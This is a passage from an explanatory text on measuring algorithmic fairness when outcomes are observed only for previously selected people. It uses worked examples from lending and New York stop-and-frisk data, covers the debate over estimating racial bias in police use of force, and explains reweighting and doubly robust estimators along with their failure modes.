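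They doubt that the strong form will hold often, because a lender that wants its money back will prefer high scores in both groups. The weak form allows for this, requiring only that, over some range of cut-offs, every value of Δₐ is greater than every value of Δ_b. Any corrected model with both cut-offs in that range then disadvantages group b. The lender in the table is an example, because its records make the model look too good for both sexes, but by more for women. The condition is easier to meet if group a also has the higher scores in the data, because group a's cut-off is then at least as high as group b's, and only pairs of cut-offs in that order matter.

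The same reasoning applies to false positive rates, for which the paper calls the condition disparate suspicion. All these conditions involve population error rates, which an evaluator rarely has, so they are more useful for predicting the direction of a gap than for calculating its size.

Past selection can leave a model unfair to a group even when the earlier decisions weren't prejudiced. In the paper's simulated loan market, the old lender approves each applicant with a probability equal to that applicant's true chance of repaying, so equally risky applicants have the same chance of approval in both groups. The model ends up unfair only because the groups differ in their finances. When the developer corrects it to give both groups the same true positive rate in the data, it is still unfair to the poorer group in the full population, at every target rate between 58% and 95%.

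Which group a model disadvantages can also depend on a small detail of the selection rule. In a set of credit card records, Kallus and Zhou treated the accepted applicants as the whole population and then removed a tenth of them. When they removed those with the lowest incomes, corrected models disadvantaged people under about 32 across a range of cut-offs. When they removed those with the lowest income per dependent, corrected models disadvantaged older people instead, across a similar range. Younger people in the records earned less but had fewer dependents.

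By Proposition 7, there is no residual unfairness if inclusion depends only on group. Residual unfairness comes from selection on features that the model also uses.

### Stop-and-frisk

New York's stop, question and frisk programme let police stop people in public on reasonable suspicion of a crime, and required a report on every stop. Officers stopped around 600,000 people in 2011, and about 90% of the stops produced no evidence of a crime. Kallus and Zhou took stops in which the officer suspected illegal possession of a weapon and trained a model to predict innocence, meaning that a search would find no weapon. They imagined the police using the model to decide whom to stop and search.

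They corrected the model separately for equal opportunity and equalized odds, then estimated its error rates for the city's population. The figures are the share of innocent people whom the model would target.

| | Equal opportunity, stop data | Equal opportunity, city | Equalized odds, stop data | Equalized odds, city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| Black | 11% | 14% | 14% | 17% |
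| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% | 14% | 19% |
| Other | 11% | 16% | 14% | 17% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% | 14% | 22% |

Both versions are fair in the stop data, but in the city both wrongly flag innocent white people least often. The equalized-odds version also misses 20% of weapon carriers of every race in the stop data, but in the city it misses 22% of white carriers and 12% of white Hispanic carriers.

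The city estimates come from reweighting the stops, and they depend on three assumptions. The first is that the right reference population is the city's residents, whom Kallus and Zhou counted by race and police precinct using 2010 survey data. The second is that the data are missing at random, meaning that among people with identical records, those the police stopped were no more likely to carry a weapon than those they didn't. The third is that, within each race and precinct, the other recorded features, including 30 possible reasons for suspicion, are as common among all residents as among the people stopped. This is the hardest to believe, because it implies that the average resident looks as suspicious as the average person an officer chose to stop.

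This limits what the table can show. Each rate covers one racial group, so reweighting can change it only by changing how much each precinct counts. The rate for white Hispanic people rises from 11% to 20% because where they live differs from where police stopped them. The estimates describe a city in which police stop each group in proportion to where its members live, for the same kinds of reasons as before, not how the model would treat a New Yorker picked at random. Still, the geographical distortion is real, and testing the model on the stop data would not reveal it.

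### Bias reversal

Rambachan and Roth study police searches too, but they assume officers act on things nobody records, such as a person's manner. An officer estimates the chance that someone is carrying contraband and searches if that chance exceeds a threshold. A biased officer has a lower threshold for Black people than for white people. A developer then trains a model on the searches to predict who is carrying contraband from race and the recorded features.

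Suppose 100 white people and 100 Black people have identical records. In each group, 50 people are behaving normally and have a 5% chance of carrying contraband, 30 seem a little nervous and have a 20% chance, and 20 are acting very suspiciously and have a 50% chance. The true average chance of carrying contraband is 18.5% in both groups.

If officers search white people only when the chance of finding contraband is at least 30%, they search 20 and find it on 10. A model trained on those searches predicts a risk of 50% for any white person with this record. If officers search Black people whenever the chance is at least 10%, they search 50 and find contraband on 16, so the model predicts 32% for a Black person with the same record. If they searched every Black person, it would predict 18.5%, which is the correct risk. The more biased the officers are against Black people, the lower the risk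 the model assigns to them. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

The proof generalises the example. Let μ be the average risk among people with a given record and race, and let U* be the difference between one person's risk, as the officer sees it, and that average. The officer searches when U* is at least t, which is the officer's threshold minus μ. The average outcome among people searched is then

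μ + average of U* among people with U* ≥ t

A lower threshold adds people whose U* is smaller than that of anyone already in the data, so the average can't rise. Predictions for white people don't change, because their threshold hasn't moved.

The theorem compares a model trained on searches by more biased officers with one trained on searches by less biased officers. It doesn't show that either model is fair, and Rambachan and Roth take no position on whether they are. In the example, the model overestimates everyone's risk unless the officers search the whole group.

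In hiring, bias against a group means its members face a higher bar and so leave fewer records, but the effect on the model is in the same direction. If a manager hires Black applicants only when they make an exceptional impression, those hired will perform better than their files suggest. A model trained on employees' performance will predict similarly high performance for all Black applicants with similar files and recommend more of them. Its predictions for the group become less accurate as the manager becomes more biased, but the errors are in the group's favour.

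The result still holds if officers make random errors in judgement, provided the errors meet certain conditions. It is less certain to hold if the model can't use race. When the recorded features don't reveal race, the extra searches of Black people can also change the model's predictions for white people who resemble those searched, and the gap between the groups can then widen or narrow.

The result also depends on what the developer trains the model to predict. With two other common prediction targets, the model inherits the officers' bias, as expected. The numbers below are the predictions for the 200 people in the example.

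| What the model predicts | Training data | White | Black | Effect of more bias against Black people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband | People searched | 50% | 32% | Prediction for Black people falls |
| Whether an officer searches | Everyone | 20% | 50% | Prediction for Black people rises |
| Whether an officer searches and finds contraband | Everyone | 10% | 16% | Prediction for Black people rises |

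A developer who fills in missing outcomes with zeros, counting everyone unsearched as carrying nothing, has chosen the case in the last row, perhaps without noticing. Bias affects only who is in the training data in the first row, but it affects the label in the other two. Rambachan and Roth also assume that officers report search results honestly. If officers planted evidence on Black people, or ignored what they found on white people, the label would be wrong in the first row as well.

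They illustrated the theory with stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013, keeping only stops that had led to a search. Using half of these, they estimated each person's chance of carrying contraband from all the information available, including the officer's stated reason for the stop. In the other half, they deleted the search results of people whose estimated chance fell below a threshold, which differed for Black and white people. They varied the thresholds so that Black people made up 80% to 95% of the remaining searches, while always keeping half of the searches. Then they trained new models without the officers' reasons.

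As the simulated bias grew, the model ranked fewer Black people in the riskier half when it predicted contraband, and more when it predicted searches or successful searches. The simulated officers follow the theory's threshold rule by design, so the simulation shows that the effect can appear with realistic records but provides no evidence that real officers search this way.

### How both results can be true

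The two papers used records from the same programme, but Kallus and Zhou gave their model the officers' reasons for suspicion, while Rambachan and Roth deliberately withheld them, treating them as unrecorded information. If the model has everything the officers used, U* is zero for everyone in the theorem, so changing the threshold does not affect the predictions and there is no bias reversal.

The papers also measure different things. Rambachan and Roth track one group's predicted risk as bias increases, with no fairness correction. Kallus and Zhou examine whether a corrected model's error rates remain equal in a wider population. The correction can even undo a reversal, because group-specific cut-offs depend only on how people rank within their own group. If selection lowers the predicted risk of every Black person without changing how they rank, the cut-off falls with the scores and the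 model picks the same people as before.

The lender in the earlier example was harsher on women with short credit histories. Those histories were on file, so the data were missing at random, and the corrected model refused too many women. If the lender had instead required women to make a better impression at an interview that left no record, the women it approved would have been better risks than their files suggested, and a model trained on their repayments would overrate other women with similar files. Real lenders may well have done both, in which case neither theorem gives the direction of the overall effect. An evaluator would need to know what the loan officers could see and how much of it was recorded in the database.

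### Success rates among the selected

The same proof explains why a popular test for bias, which economists call an outcome test, can fail. The test compares average outcomes among those selected, but these depend on how risk is spread above the threshold as well as on the threshold. If searches of Black people turn up contraband less often than searches of white people, that therefore doesn't prove that officers search Black people on weaker grounds. The same problem arises when people compare default rates among approved borrowers or the performance of new recruits.

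In these invented cases, officers search 100 people of each race.

| | Officers' threshold | People searched, by their chance of carrying contraband | Searches that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, white | 10% | 50 at 15%, 50 at 60% | 37.5% |
| Case A, Black | 10% | 80 at 15%, 20 at 60% | 24% |
| Case B, white | 30% | 100 at 35% | 35% |
| Case B, Black | 10% | 50 at 15%, 50 at 60% | 37.5% |

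In case A, the officers apply one threshold to everyone, but searches of Black people succeed much less often, so the test wrongly indicates bias. In case B, the officers search Black people on much weaker grounds, yet the test suggests that the officers are slightly stricter with white people. The threshold is reflected in the success rate among borderline cases, the people an officer only just decided to search. Records rarely identify these borderline cases, so an overall success rate mixes them with people any officer would have searched.

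The test does work if the two groups have the same distribution of risk, since a lower threshold then can't produce a higher success rate. Predictive parity has the same weakness when used to test a model's cut-offs.

### Police records and the use of force

Comparing outcomes only among people who were selected can also hide bias in how they are treated afterwards. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, examined studies that compare how often police use force on people of different races after stopping them. These studies usually control for differences between the recorded stops, but the records leave out everyone an officer saw and did not stop.

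Suppose police see 100 white people and 100 minority people doing something serious, such as fighting. They stop all 200 and use force on 40% of each group. They also see 100 people from each group doing something trivial. They let the white people go, stop the minority people and use force on 10% of them. Police have then used force in 40% of white stops but only 25% of minority stops (50 of 200). The stop records make the police look gentler with minorities, even though they used force on 50 minority people and 40 white people who were behaving in the same ways.

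Knox and colleagues correct the comparison with ρ, the share of minority stops that officers would not have made if the person had been white. Their formula for the average effect of race on the minority people stopped simplifies to

force rate in minority stops − (1 − ρ) × force rate in white stops

In the example, ρ is one half, so the effect is 25% − 20%, or 5 percentage points. Over 200 stops, that is 10 extra uses of force, which is the correct number.

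They then reanalysed a 2019 study by the economist Roland Fryer, using about five million New York stops from 2003 to 2013. Black and Hispanic people experienced force 779,894 times in these records. The usual method implies that about 10% of those cases would not have happened to a white person, but the corrected estimate is 39%. For handcuffing, the estimated number of Black and Hispanic people affected rises from 10,000 to about 56,000.

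Most of that increase comes from ρ, which can't be estimated from the stop records. For Black people, Knox and colleagues used 0.32, based on an earlier study that compared the city's stops in 1998 and 1999 with each group's previous arrests. The figure is the share of stops of Black people that those arrests could not explain. If the usual method puts the share of discriminatory force at 10%, a ρ of 0.32 raises it to roughly 1 − 0.68 × 0.90, or 39%, while a ρ of 0.10 would raise it to only 19%. Knox and colleagues consider 0.32 cautious, because past arrests may themselves reflect discrimination.

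An outcome test supports this estimate, giving a ρ of at least 0.34. If officers stop minority people for everything they would stop white people for, plus some weaker cases, then ρ must be at least one minus the ratio of the minority success rate to the white one. The test requires Black and white people to be alike in the situations where police see them, after controlling for the recorded facts. In case A, where they are not alike, the formula would give a ρ of at least 0.36 when the true value is zero. The two estimates agree closely, which is some reassurance, but they could both be too high if the controls miss real differences in behaviour.

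The whole method relies on that assumption of likeness, and on three others:

- the records include every use of force;
- officers never stop a white person whom they would have let pass if the person were from a minority;
- force is at least as likely in stops that officers would make whatever the person's race as in discriminatory stops.

The paper has had two corrections. The *Erratum* (2020) lowered one estimate, the number of extra cases per 1,000 encounters in which police pushed Hispanic people against a wall, from at least 26 to at least 22. In *Corrigendum*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026) reported that a coding error had set ρ to 0.35 instead of 0.32 for Black people in one table. The corrected figures differ slightly, and the conclusions stand.

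### The replies

In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) defend studying later decisions separately from earlier ones. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads a file on someone the police have arrested and decides whether to bring charges. The arrest may have been discriminatory, but it happened before the prosecutor learned the person's race. A researcher can therefore ask whether the prosecutor would have decided differently if the file had given another race.

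Answering that question requires a condition called subset ignorability. Among arrested people with the same recorded features, race must be unrelated both to what the prosecutor would decide if the file said "Black" and to what they would decide if it said "white". This is plausible if the researcher has everything the prosecutor saw. It fails if, for example, the prosecutor had witness statements that the researcher lacks, and these were more common in white people's cases.

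In *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) reply that for the use of force, the condition holds only if separate biases happen to cancel out exactly. If officers stop white people for assault but minority people for both assault and jaywalking, the two sets of stops differ in ways that the records may not show. Knox and colleagues accept that the condition holds automatically if no unrecorded factor influences both decisions. That is realistic for a prosecutor who works only from a file, but much less so for an officer whose suspicion leads first to a stop and then to force. Gaebler and colleagues themselves call the use of force a challenging case, because the same person makes both decisions.

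Part of the dispute is about which question to ask. In the example of the 300 stops, officers use force equally often on white and minority people in serious cases, and nothing suggests that they would treat white people differently in trivial ones. A study of the decision to use force alone should therefore find no discrimination. The raw comparison gives −15 percentage points, and the combined effect of the decisions to stop and to use force is +5 for the minority people stopped. When a model handles only the cases that an earlier screening passed on, an evaluator must likewise choose whether to study the model alone or together with the screening.

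In *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020) object to studying only recorded stops for another reason: the effect of race among people stopped can have the opposite sign to the effect among everyone police see. Imagine 1,000 encounters, 900 of them with white people. In 3% of encounters, officers would stop the person only if they were a minority, and in 2%, only if they were white, so minority people are worse off overall. But the records will contain about three stops of the first kind and 18 of the second, so among recorded stops, being white looks like the disadvantage. Knox and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the second kind doesn't occur.

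Zhao and colleagues prefer to compare the risk of force across all encounters:

risk ratio = force rate in Black stops / force rate in white stops × odds that a person stopped is Black / odds that a person encountered is Black

In New York the first ratio is 1.29, so a stopped Black person was 29% more likely to experience force than a stopped white person. Multiplying by the second ratio raises the estimate to between 13.6 and 32.3, depending on which survey supplies the last term.

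Those figures are much less certain than the 1.29. No survey counts the people whom police see, so Zhao and colleagues used the racial make-up of the metropolitan area's residents, or of people in a national survey about contact with police. If officers patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, they see more Black people than the surveys imply, and the estimated ratio is too high. Knox and colleagues had already questioned using residents in this way, because police often stop people who live elsewhere. The Central Park precinct is an extreme case, with only 25 residents in the census data. It is more certain that the true ratio is at least 1.29, which holds if officers stop Black people at least as readily as white people in comparable situations.

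The note *bias both ways* challenges the claim that stop records always understate discrimination. In its hypothetical example, diligent officers make many stops and seldom use force, while lazy officers make few stops but are often violent towards minorities. Diligent officers stop 50% of the white people and 60% of the minority people they see, and lazy officers stop 10% and 20%. Being from a minority raises the chance of being stopped by only a fifth with a diligent officer but doubles it with a lazy one. Discriminatory stops are therefore more likely to involve a violent officer, which contradicts the last assumption listed above.

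In the note's example, police use force in 37.5% of minority stops and 10% of white stops, a difference of 27.5 points. The average effect of race across all recorded stops is 26.4 points, so the records slightly overstate it. The example doesn't undermine the 39% estimate, because that estimate covers only the minority people whom police stopped, and the formula for that group doesn't use the disputed assumption. In the example, the effect for that group is 30 points, so the records still understate it.

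Later work also found that selection matters. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) estimated that Black people were 1.38 times as likely to experience force in New York precincts where 20% of residents were Black as in precincts where 80% were. Without a correction for selection, they appeared less likely to experience force in the 20% precincts. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (2026) used the New York records to test two assumptions together. The method assumes a level of discrimination in stops, adjusts the data for it, and then calculates how much the result would change if police met Black and white people in different circumstances. At plausible levels of discrimination in stops, a substantial racial disparity in force appears.

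Better data would resolve more of these problems than further adjustments to the same records. Knox and colleagues show that estimating the overall effect of race requires only two more numbers, the total police encounters with each group, broken down by circumstances where these matter. For traffic stops, they suggest getting the numbers from highway cameras, which photograph cars whether or not an officer pulls them over. Researchers could match the licence plates to police records to see who was never stopped. They would still need to control for differences between drivers, and the method would probably capture too few shootings to study them.

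## Reweighting the sample to match the reference population

An evaluator who can't observe outcomes for the people missing from a dataset may still know their features. A bank, for example, has the application forms of the people it refused. The evaluator can then give more weight to borrowers who resemble the refused applicants and less to those who are over-represented, so that the weighted sample has the same mix of features as the reference population.

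Suppose a lender wants its fairness claim to cover everyone who applies for a loan. It has repayment records for 1,000 past borrowers from each of two groups, A and B. Some people have thin credit files, meaning little of their past borrowing is on record. The lender's new model has a true positive rate of 0.5 for people with thin files and 0.9 for everyone else. People with thin files repay as often as others.

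| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Thin files among borrowers | 10% | 10% |
| Thin files among applicants | 10% | 50% |
| True positive rate, unweighted | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| True positive rate, weighted to match applicants | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The weight for each kind of person is their share of the applicants divided by their share of the borrowers. In group B, the weight is 50/10 = 5 for people with thin files and 50/90 = 0.56 for the rest. The 100 borrowers with thin files now count as 500 people in total, and the other 900 also count as 500. Group B's true positive rate becomes 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70, and the apparent gap of zero between the groups becomes 0.16.

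The cost is precision, because half of group B's result now depends on 100 people. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights = 1,000² / (100 × 5² + 900 × 0.56²) ≈ 360

The 1,000 weighted records give about as much precision as 360 unweighted ones. Only people who repaid count towards a true positive rate, so if 80% did, the effective sample size is about 290. The standard error for group B rises from 1.2 to 2.9 percentage points, and a 95% interval for the gap runs from about 10 to 22 percentage points.

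### Why the weights work

Kallus and Zhou prove the general result as their Proposition 6. Let S = 1 for people with a recorded outcome and T = 1 for members of the reference population. The weight for someone in group a with features x is

w(x, a) = P(X = x | A = a, T = 1) / P(X = x | A = a, S = 1)

The true positive rate in the reference population is the share of the group who would repay and get approved, divided by the share who would repay. The first of these shares is

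P(Ŷ = 1, Y = 1 | A = a, T = 1) = Σₓ P(X = x | A = a, T = 1) × P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a, T = 1) × P(Ŷ = 1 | X = x, A = a)

The last factor is the model's own behaviour, which the evaluator knows. By the definition of the weight, the first factor equals w(x, a) × P(X = x | A = a, S = 1). The middle factor is the repayment rate among people with a given record, and the evaluator has no outcomes from the reference population with which to calculate it. This is where the outcomes have to be missing at random, so that

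P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a, T = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a, S = 1)

After both substitutions, everything on the right comes from the labelled data and the weights. The share who would repay works out the same way, without the last factor. In a group's records, the estimate is therefore

true positive rate = total weight of borrowers who repaid and whom the model approves / total weight of borrowers who repaid

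Doubling every weight in a group doesn't change the result, because the weights appear in both the numerator and the denominator. The same calculation over borrowers who defaulted gives the false positive rate, and the weighted share of approved borrowers who repaid gives the precision. For demographic parity, an evaluator who has individual records for the reference population can run the model on those records and count the approvals.

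The assumption is reasonable if the lender chose borrowers using only the recorded features. Kallus and Zhou point out that it can still fail if applicants select themselves. For example, someone with a better offer from another bank may turn the loan down, and people who get better offers are probably more creditworthy than their files suggest. If the reference population includes people who never applied, the assumption has to hold for them too.

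A model needs a weighted test even if its scores stay correct in the full population, because its average performance in each group generally changes with the mix of people, as Pfohl and colleagues note.

In Kallus and Zhou's simulated loan market, a correction based only on approved borrowers still left extra harshness towards the poorer group. Weighting the borrowers removed it.

### The procedure

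1. Obtain unlabelled data on the reference population. Individual records with the same features as the labelled data are best. Margins, which are published totals such as the number of residents by race and district, are a weaker substitute.
2. Model inclusion, by estimating how the chance of having a recorded outcome depends on the features within each group.
3. Turn the estimates into weights.
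4. Compute each group's weighted rates and the gap between them, and show the unweighted figures alongside.
5. Check overlap. Every kind of person in the reference population needs some counterparts among the labelled records, and no small set of records should dominate the result.
6. Report uncertainty, including uncertainty about the weights.

The second and third steps depend on what data the evaluator has. A lender that kept all its applications can weight each borrower by one divided by their estimated chance of approval. Suppose 2,000 people from group B applied, 1,000 of them with thin files, and the lender approved 100 of those and 900 of the others. The weights are then 10 for borrowers with thin files and 1.11 for the rest. Both are twice the earlier weights, so the result is the same 0.70.

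If the reference data are a separate sample, the evaluator can pool them with the labelled data and train a classifier to predict which sample each record came from. A record's weight is proportional to the odds that it came from the reference sample. With 1,000 borrowers and 1,000 applicants from group B, the odds are 500 to 100 for thin files and 500 to 900 for the rest, which again gives weights of 5 and 0.56. With dozens of features, a simple table of counts is not enough, so evaluators typically use logistic regression or a more flexible model.

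Reweighting with margins requires a further assumption about the features they leave out, like the one behind the stop-and-frisk estimates. For those estimates, Kallus and Zhou also used Laplace smoothing, which adds a small amount to every count so that sparse cells don't produce extreme ratios. They capped the weights at 10.

For the last step, the evaluator can draw repeated bootstrap samples from both the labelled and the reference data, refitting the inclusion model each time so that the interval reflects uncertainty about the weights. The interval still accounts only for chance variation. If the outcomes aren't missing at random, it will be centred on the wrong number.

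### Predicting the missing outcomes

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes an alternative to weighting, which is to train a second model on the known outcomes, use it to predict the missing ones, and compute the metric from the predictions. According to the paper, these predictions will contain errors and can amplify biases in the available data.

Suppose such a model predicts that only 40% of group B's applicants with thin files would repay, when 80% actually would, but is otherwise accurate. Among 1,000 applicants, it predicts 200 creditworthy people with thin files and 400 without. The lender's model would approve 100 of the first group and 360 of the second. The estimated true positive rate is therefore 460/600, or 0.77, but the true rate is 0.70.

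A doubly robust estimate uses the weights to correct the predictions. Of the 100 borrowers with thin files, 80 repaid, compared with a predicted 40. Each has a weight of 5, so the evaluator adds 5 × (80 − 40) = 200 creditworthy people. The lender's model approves 40 of the 80 who repaid, compared with a predicted 20, so the evaluator also adds 5 × (40 − 20) = 100 approvals. The corrected rate is 560/800 = 0.70. If the predictions had been right and the weights wrong, the weights would have multiplied only chance errors, and the estimate would also have been right. The estimate is badly wrong only if both the weights and the predictions are badly wrong.

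Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, developed an estimator of this kind for models that pass through two filters. A hospital might know the diagnosis only for patients whom its doctors tested, and another hospital with different patients might then want to use the model. The weight is a product:

(how common the features are at the new hospital / how common they are at the old one) × 1 / (chance that the old hospital tested a patient with those features)

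They assume that testing depended only on recorded features, that patients with the same features have the same risk at both hospitals, that every kind of patient had some chance of being tested, and that no kind of patient is vastly more common at the new hospital. Their method estimates a model's average error, and they suggest applying it to subgroups to assess fairness. A true positive rate is a ratio of two averages, so an evaluator could estimate each average separately and then divide, as in the lending example.

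They tested the estimator on American intensive-care records, keeping the real patients' features but simulating the outcomes and testing decisions so they knew the right answer. The estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals whose patients differed from those at the original one. Methods that corrected for only one filter were more biased, and so was simple weighting without predictions. The estimator's advantage in total error, which includes noise, was less consistent. At two of the three hospitals, a method that corrected for only one filter did about as well, and at the third the intervals were too wide to show which method was best.

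They also applied the methods to real laboratory results, which exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. Nobody knows the right answer for these data, so they couldn't tell which method was most accurate, but simple weighting again gave relatively wide intervals.

### When inclusion depends on the outcome

Weighting on features can turn a correct figure into a wrong one. The earlier group of 1,000 applicants was evenly split between long and short credit histories. If we remove half of those who would repay, regardless of history, the unweighted true positive rate is still the correct 0.80. But only 300 of the remaining 750 people have long histories, so an evaluator who assumes that outcomes are missing at random will weight them by 1.25 and the others by 0.83. The weighted true positive rate is then 0.83.

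Asiaee and Aryan, who assume selection of this kind in their work on changing outcome rates, accordingly leave equalized odds alone. What the evaluator needs from the unlabelled data is the prevalence p, the share of each group who would repay. Several methods can estimate it. One of them rearranges the formula for the approval rate:

p = (approval rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The model approves half of the full group, and its error rates in the data are still right, so p = (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5. The precision in the full group is then 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.80, which is the correct value.

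In practice, selection can depend on features and outcomes together. De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?*, allow for this by assuming that the people with each outcome fall into overlapping subtypes. People who repay might include salaried people with long credit histories and recent immigrants with short ones. Selection can change how common each subtype is, and can do so differently for people who repay and people who default. The method also assumes that selection leaves the distribution of features within each subtype unchanged, which the paper calls sub-class-conditional invariance. The recent immigrants in the data must therefore resemble those outside it.

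Their weights compare people with the same outcome. For someone in group g who repaid, the weight is

P(X = x | Y = 1, A = g) in the reference population / P(X = x | Y = 1, A = g) in the labelled data

The average of Ŷ × weight over a group's labelled repayers estimates the group's true positive rate. The numerator is hard to estimate because the reference records don't show who would repay. The researchers assume that each subtype's features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The expectation-maximization algorithm then alternates between estimating the chance that each unlabelled record belongs to each subtype and updating the subtypes' shapes and shares to match. This also gives an estimate of each group's prevalence, which the researchers combine with the error rates to calculate precision.

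A second version of the estimator averages over labelled repayers from every group and changes the denominator to match. It uses more records, which helps when one group is small, and it works even when group membership is recorded only in the reference data.

They tested both versions on artificial datasets of 25,000 records, measuring gaps in true positive rates, false positive rates and precision. Without correction, the average error in the measured gap reached 0.25 to 0.4 under the strongest selection, but with correction it grew only slightly as selection became stronger. The version that relies on each group's own records did worst when only a tenth of the records had labels and the minority made up 5% of those, leaving about 125 labelled minority records. In that setting, it was slightly less accurate for the gaps in true and false positive rates than an older method that ignores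 selection bias.

These tests favour the method because the researchers generated the data from Gaussian subtypes and gave the algorithm the correct number of subtypes. The tests show that the method works when its assumptions hold. An evaluator with real data would have to choose the number of subtypes and would have no outcomes from the reference population to check the result against.

De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues then applied the second version to MutPred2, a tool that predicts whether a small genetic variant causes disease. The labelled variants came from ClinVar, a database built from patient data that often omits ancestry. The unlabelled ones came from gnomAD, which covers the general population and records ancestry. Each group was a set of variants seen in only one ancestral population, and the groups contained 851,704 variants in total.

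The researchers compared European variants with those of four other populations on three metrics at three clinical cut-offs. All 36 gaps were below 2.1 percentage points, although 15 were statistically significant. True positive rates differed most between European variants (56.6%) and African and African American ones (55.5%). The researchers conclude that there is minimal evidence of unfairness. That conclusion is reasonable if the subtypes describe the variants well, but it does not cover variants that several populations share.

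### Weights in training

Developers can also weight a model's training data. This changes the model, whereas weighting an evaluation changes only the measurement. Training data that better matches the population doesn't guarantee a fairer model. Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, found that more representative training datasets frequently produced less fair classifiers, and that over-sampling an under-represented group could increase the bias against it. But more representative data can also make a model fairer, as in their example of the Framingham Heart Study. Its original participants were nearly all white, and its formulas for predicting heart disease were inaccurate for other Americans. Formulas that researchers derived from more diverse patients worked about equally well across races.

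Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, study how strong training weights should be. They assume that only each group's share of the training data is wrong. For example, women might make up 10% of the training data and 50% of the deployment population, but the women in the data are typical of women in general. Rates within each group then need no correction, but a model that minimises average error will mostly learn to fit men.

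Let λ be the share of the total weight that women receive, π their share of the deployment population, and n₁ and n₀ the numbers of women and men in the training data. The paper shows that the model's expected excess error is at most

C₁ × (λ − π)² + C₂ × (λ²/n₁ + (1 − λ)²/n₀)

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the problem. The first term is the penalty for training on the wrong mix. The second is the effect of chance, which grows with the squared weights. Full weighting sets λ = π and removes the first term, but with few women in the data the second can become large. The bound is lowest at a value of λ between women's share of the training data and their share of the deployment population. Asiaee and Aryan call this shrinkage, and in practice they choose the amount by testing several values on held-out data. Less shrinkage is needed as the dataset grows.

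In a simulation with 2,000 people, of whom 10% were from the minority group in training and 50% in deployment, the best λ was about 0.30. It gave an average log loss, a measure of error, of 0.542, compared with 0.556 for full weighting and 0.551 for no weighting. Results varied by about 0.04 between runs, so the benefit was modest. In a harsher test on the Adult income data, with 500 training records, 1% of them from women, full weighting averaged 81.3% accuracy and varied by 2.2 percentage points between runs. Without weights, accuracy averaged 82.1% and varied by 0.6 points.

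Evaluation weights involve the same trade-off. In the lending example, the expected squared error in group B's true positive rate is lowest when thin files make up 49% of the weighted sample, just below their real share of 50%. With a tenth as many borrowers, the best share would be 42%. Shrinking the weights moves the estimate towards the unweighted figure, which hides the gap in this example, so evaluators who shrink them should also report the fully weighted result.

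Asiaee and Aryan are mainly concerned with how researchers judge fairness methods. A constraint such as demographic parity usually lowers a model's accuracy, but some studies find an increase. Asiaee and Aryan argue that this can happen simply because the proportions of men and women in the training data don't match the test population. If the training data are mostly from men, the unconstrained model mostly fits men. The constraint makes the model take more account of women, which can raise accuracy when half of the test population are women. The constraint then partly corrects the mismatch by accident, and explicit weights would correct it better.

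They illustrate this with 1,000 training records from the Adult dataset, 5% of them for women. On a test population that was half women, a model with a demographic parity constraint was 76.2% accurate and an ordinary model 74.8%, so the constraint seemed to raise accuracy by 1.4 points. But an unconstrained model with shrinkage weights was 77.5% accurate, 1.3 points higher than the constrained model.

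The size of this effect is doubtful. The ordinary model's accuracy was 82.3% in the harsher test, which had the same number of records and only 1% women, so 74.8% looks oddly low. The reasoning doesn't depend on that figure, though, and a comparison with a properly weighted baseline is easy to run. The reasoning also doesn't imply that every such gain is spurious. Blum and Stangl, whom the paper cites, proved that a fairness constraint can recover the best possible model when a disadvantaged group's labels are noisy or its successful members are missing from the data.

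### How the method fails, and what the evaluator sees

Weights can't represent people who have no counterparts in the data. If the lender had refused everyone in group B with a thin file, its records would give a true positive rate of 0.9 for the other half of the group and no estimate for this half. The rate for all creditworthy applicants in group B could then be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95. A table of feature combinations that are common in the reference population but rare or absent among the labelled records will reveal the problem. A logistic regression may not, because it assigns a small positive chance of inclusion even to kinds of people the lender never approved, and the weights on the labelled records look normal. The evaluator can report the range, or limit the claim to people like those in the data and say who is left out.

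Predictions can sometimes fill such a gap. In Ulichney and Coston's simulations, their estimator stayed unbiased as labels became scarce for patients at one extreme of the features. This works only if the pattern among labelled patients also holds in the range where no patients have labels.

A wrong inclusion model often leaves poor balance, meaning the weighted sample still differs from the reference population in some recorded feature. Suppose 80 of the 100 borrowers with thin files in group B have a steady salary, but only half of the group's applicants with thin files do. Among these borrowers, the lender's model has a true positive rate of 0.6 for those with a salary and 0.1 for those without, and both repay equally often. Weights based only on credit files still give a true positive rate of 0.70 for group B, while weights that also account for salary give 0.625. Comparing the share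 of people with a steady salary in the reference population and the sample weighted only on credit files would have exposed the omission.

The better weights are also more extreme. Each of the 20 borrowers with a thin file and no salary now counts as 12.5 people, and the effective sample size falls from 360 to about 240. The warning signs of extreme weights are a small effective sample, a handful of records that account for much of the total weight, and a result that changes noticeably when the evaluator removes one of those records.

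Clipping, which sets a maximum weight, makes the result steadier but leaves part of the original bias. In the first version of the example, a cap of 2 would lower the weight on thin files from 5 to 2. Group B's true positive rate would be estimated at 0.79 and the gap at 0.07, less than half its real size. Since a cap can shrink a gap this much, the evaluator should choose it before seeing the results and also report the unclipped estimate.

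If an unrecorded factor affects selection, the weighted sample can match the reference population on every recorded feature and still give a wrong fairness estimate. In Ulichney and Coston's simulations, all the methods became more biased as a hidden factor more strongly influenced both testing and outcomes.

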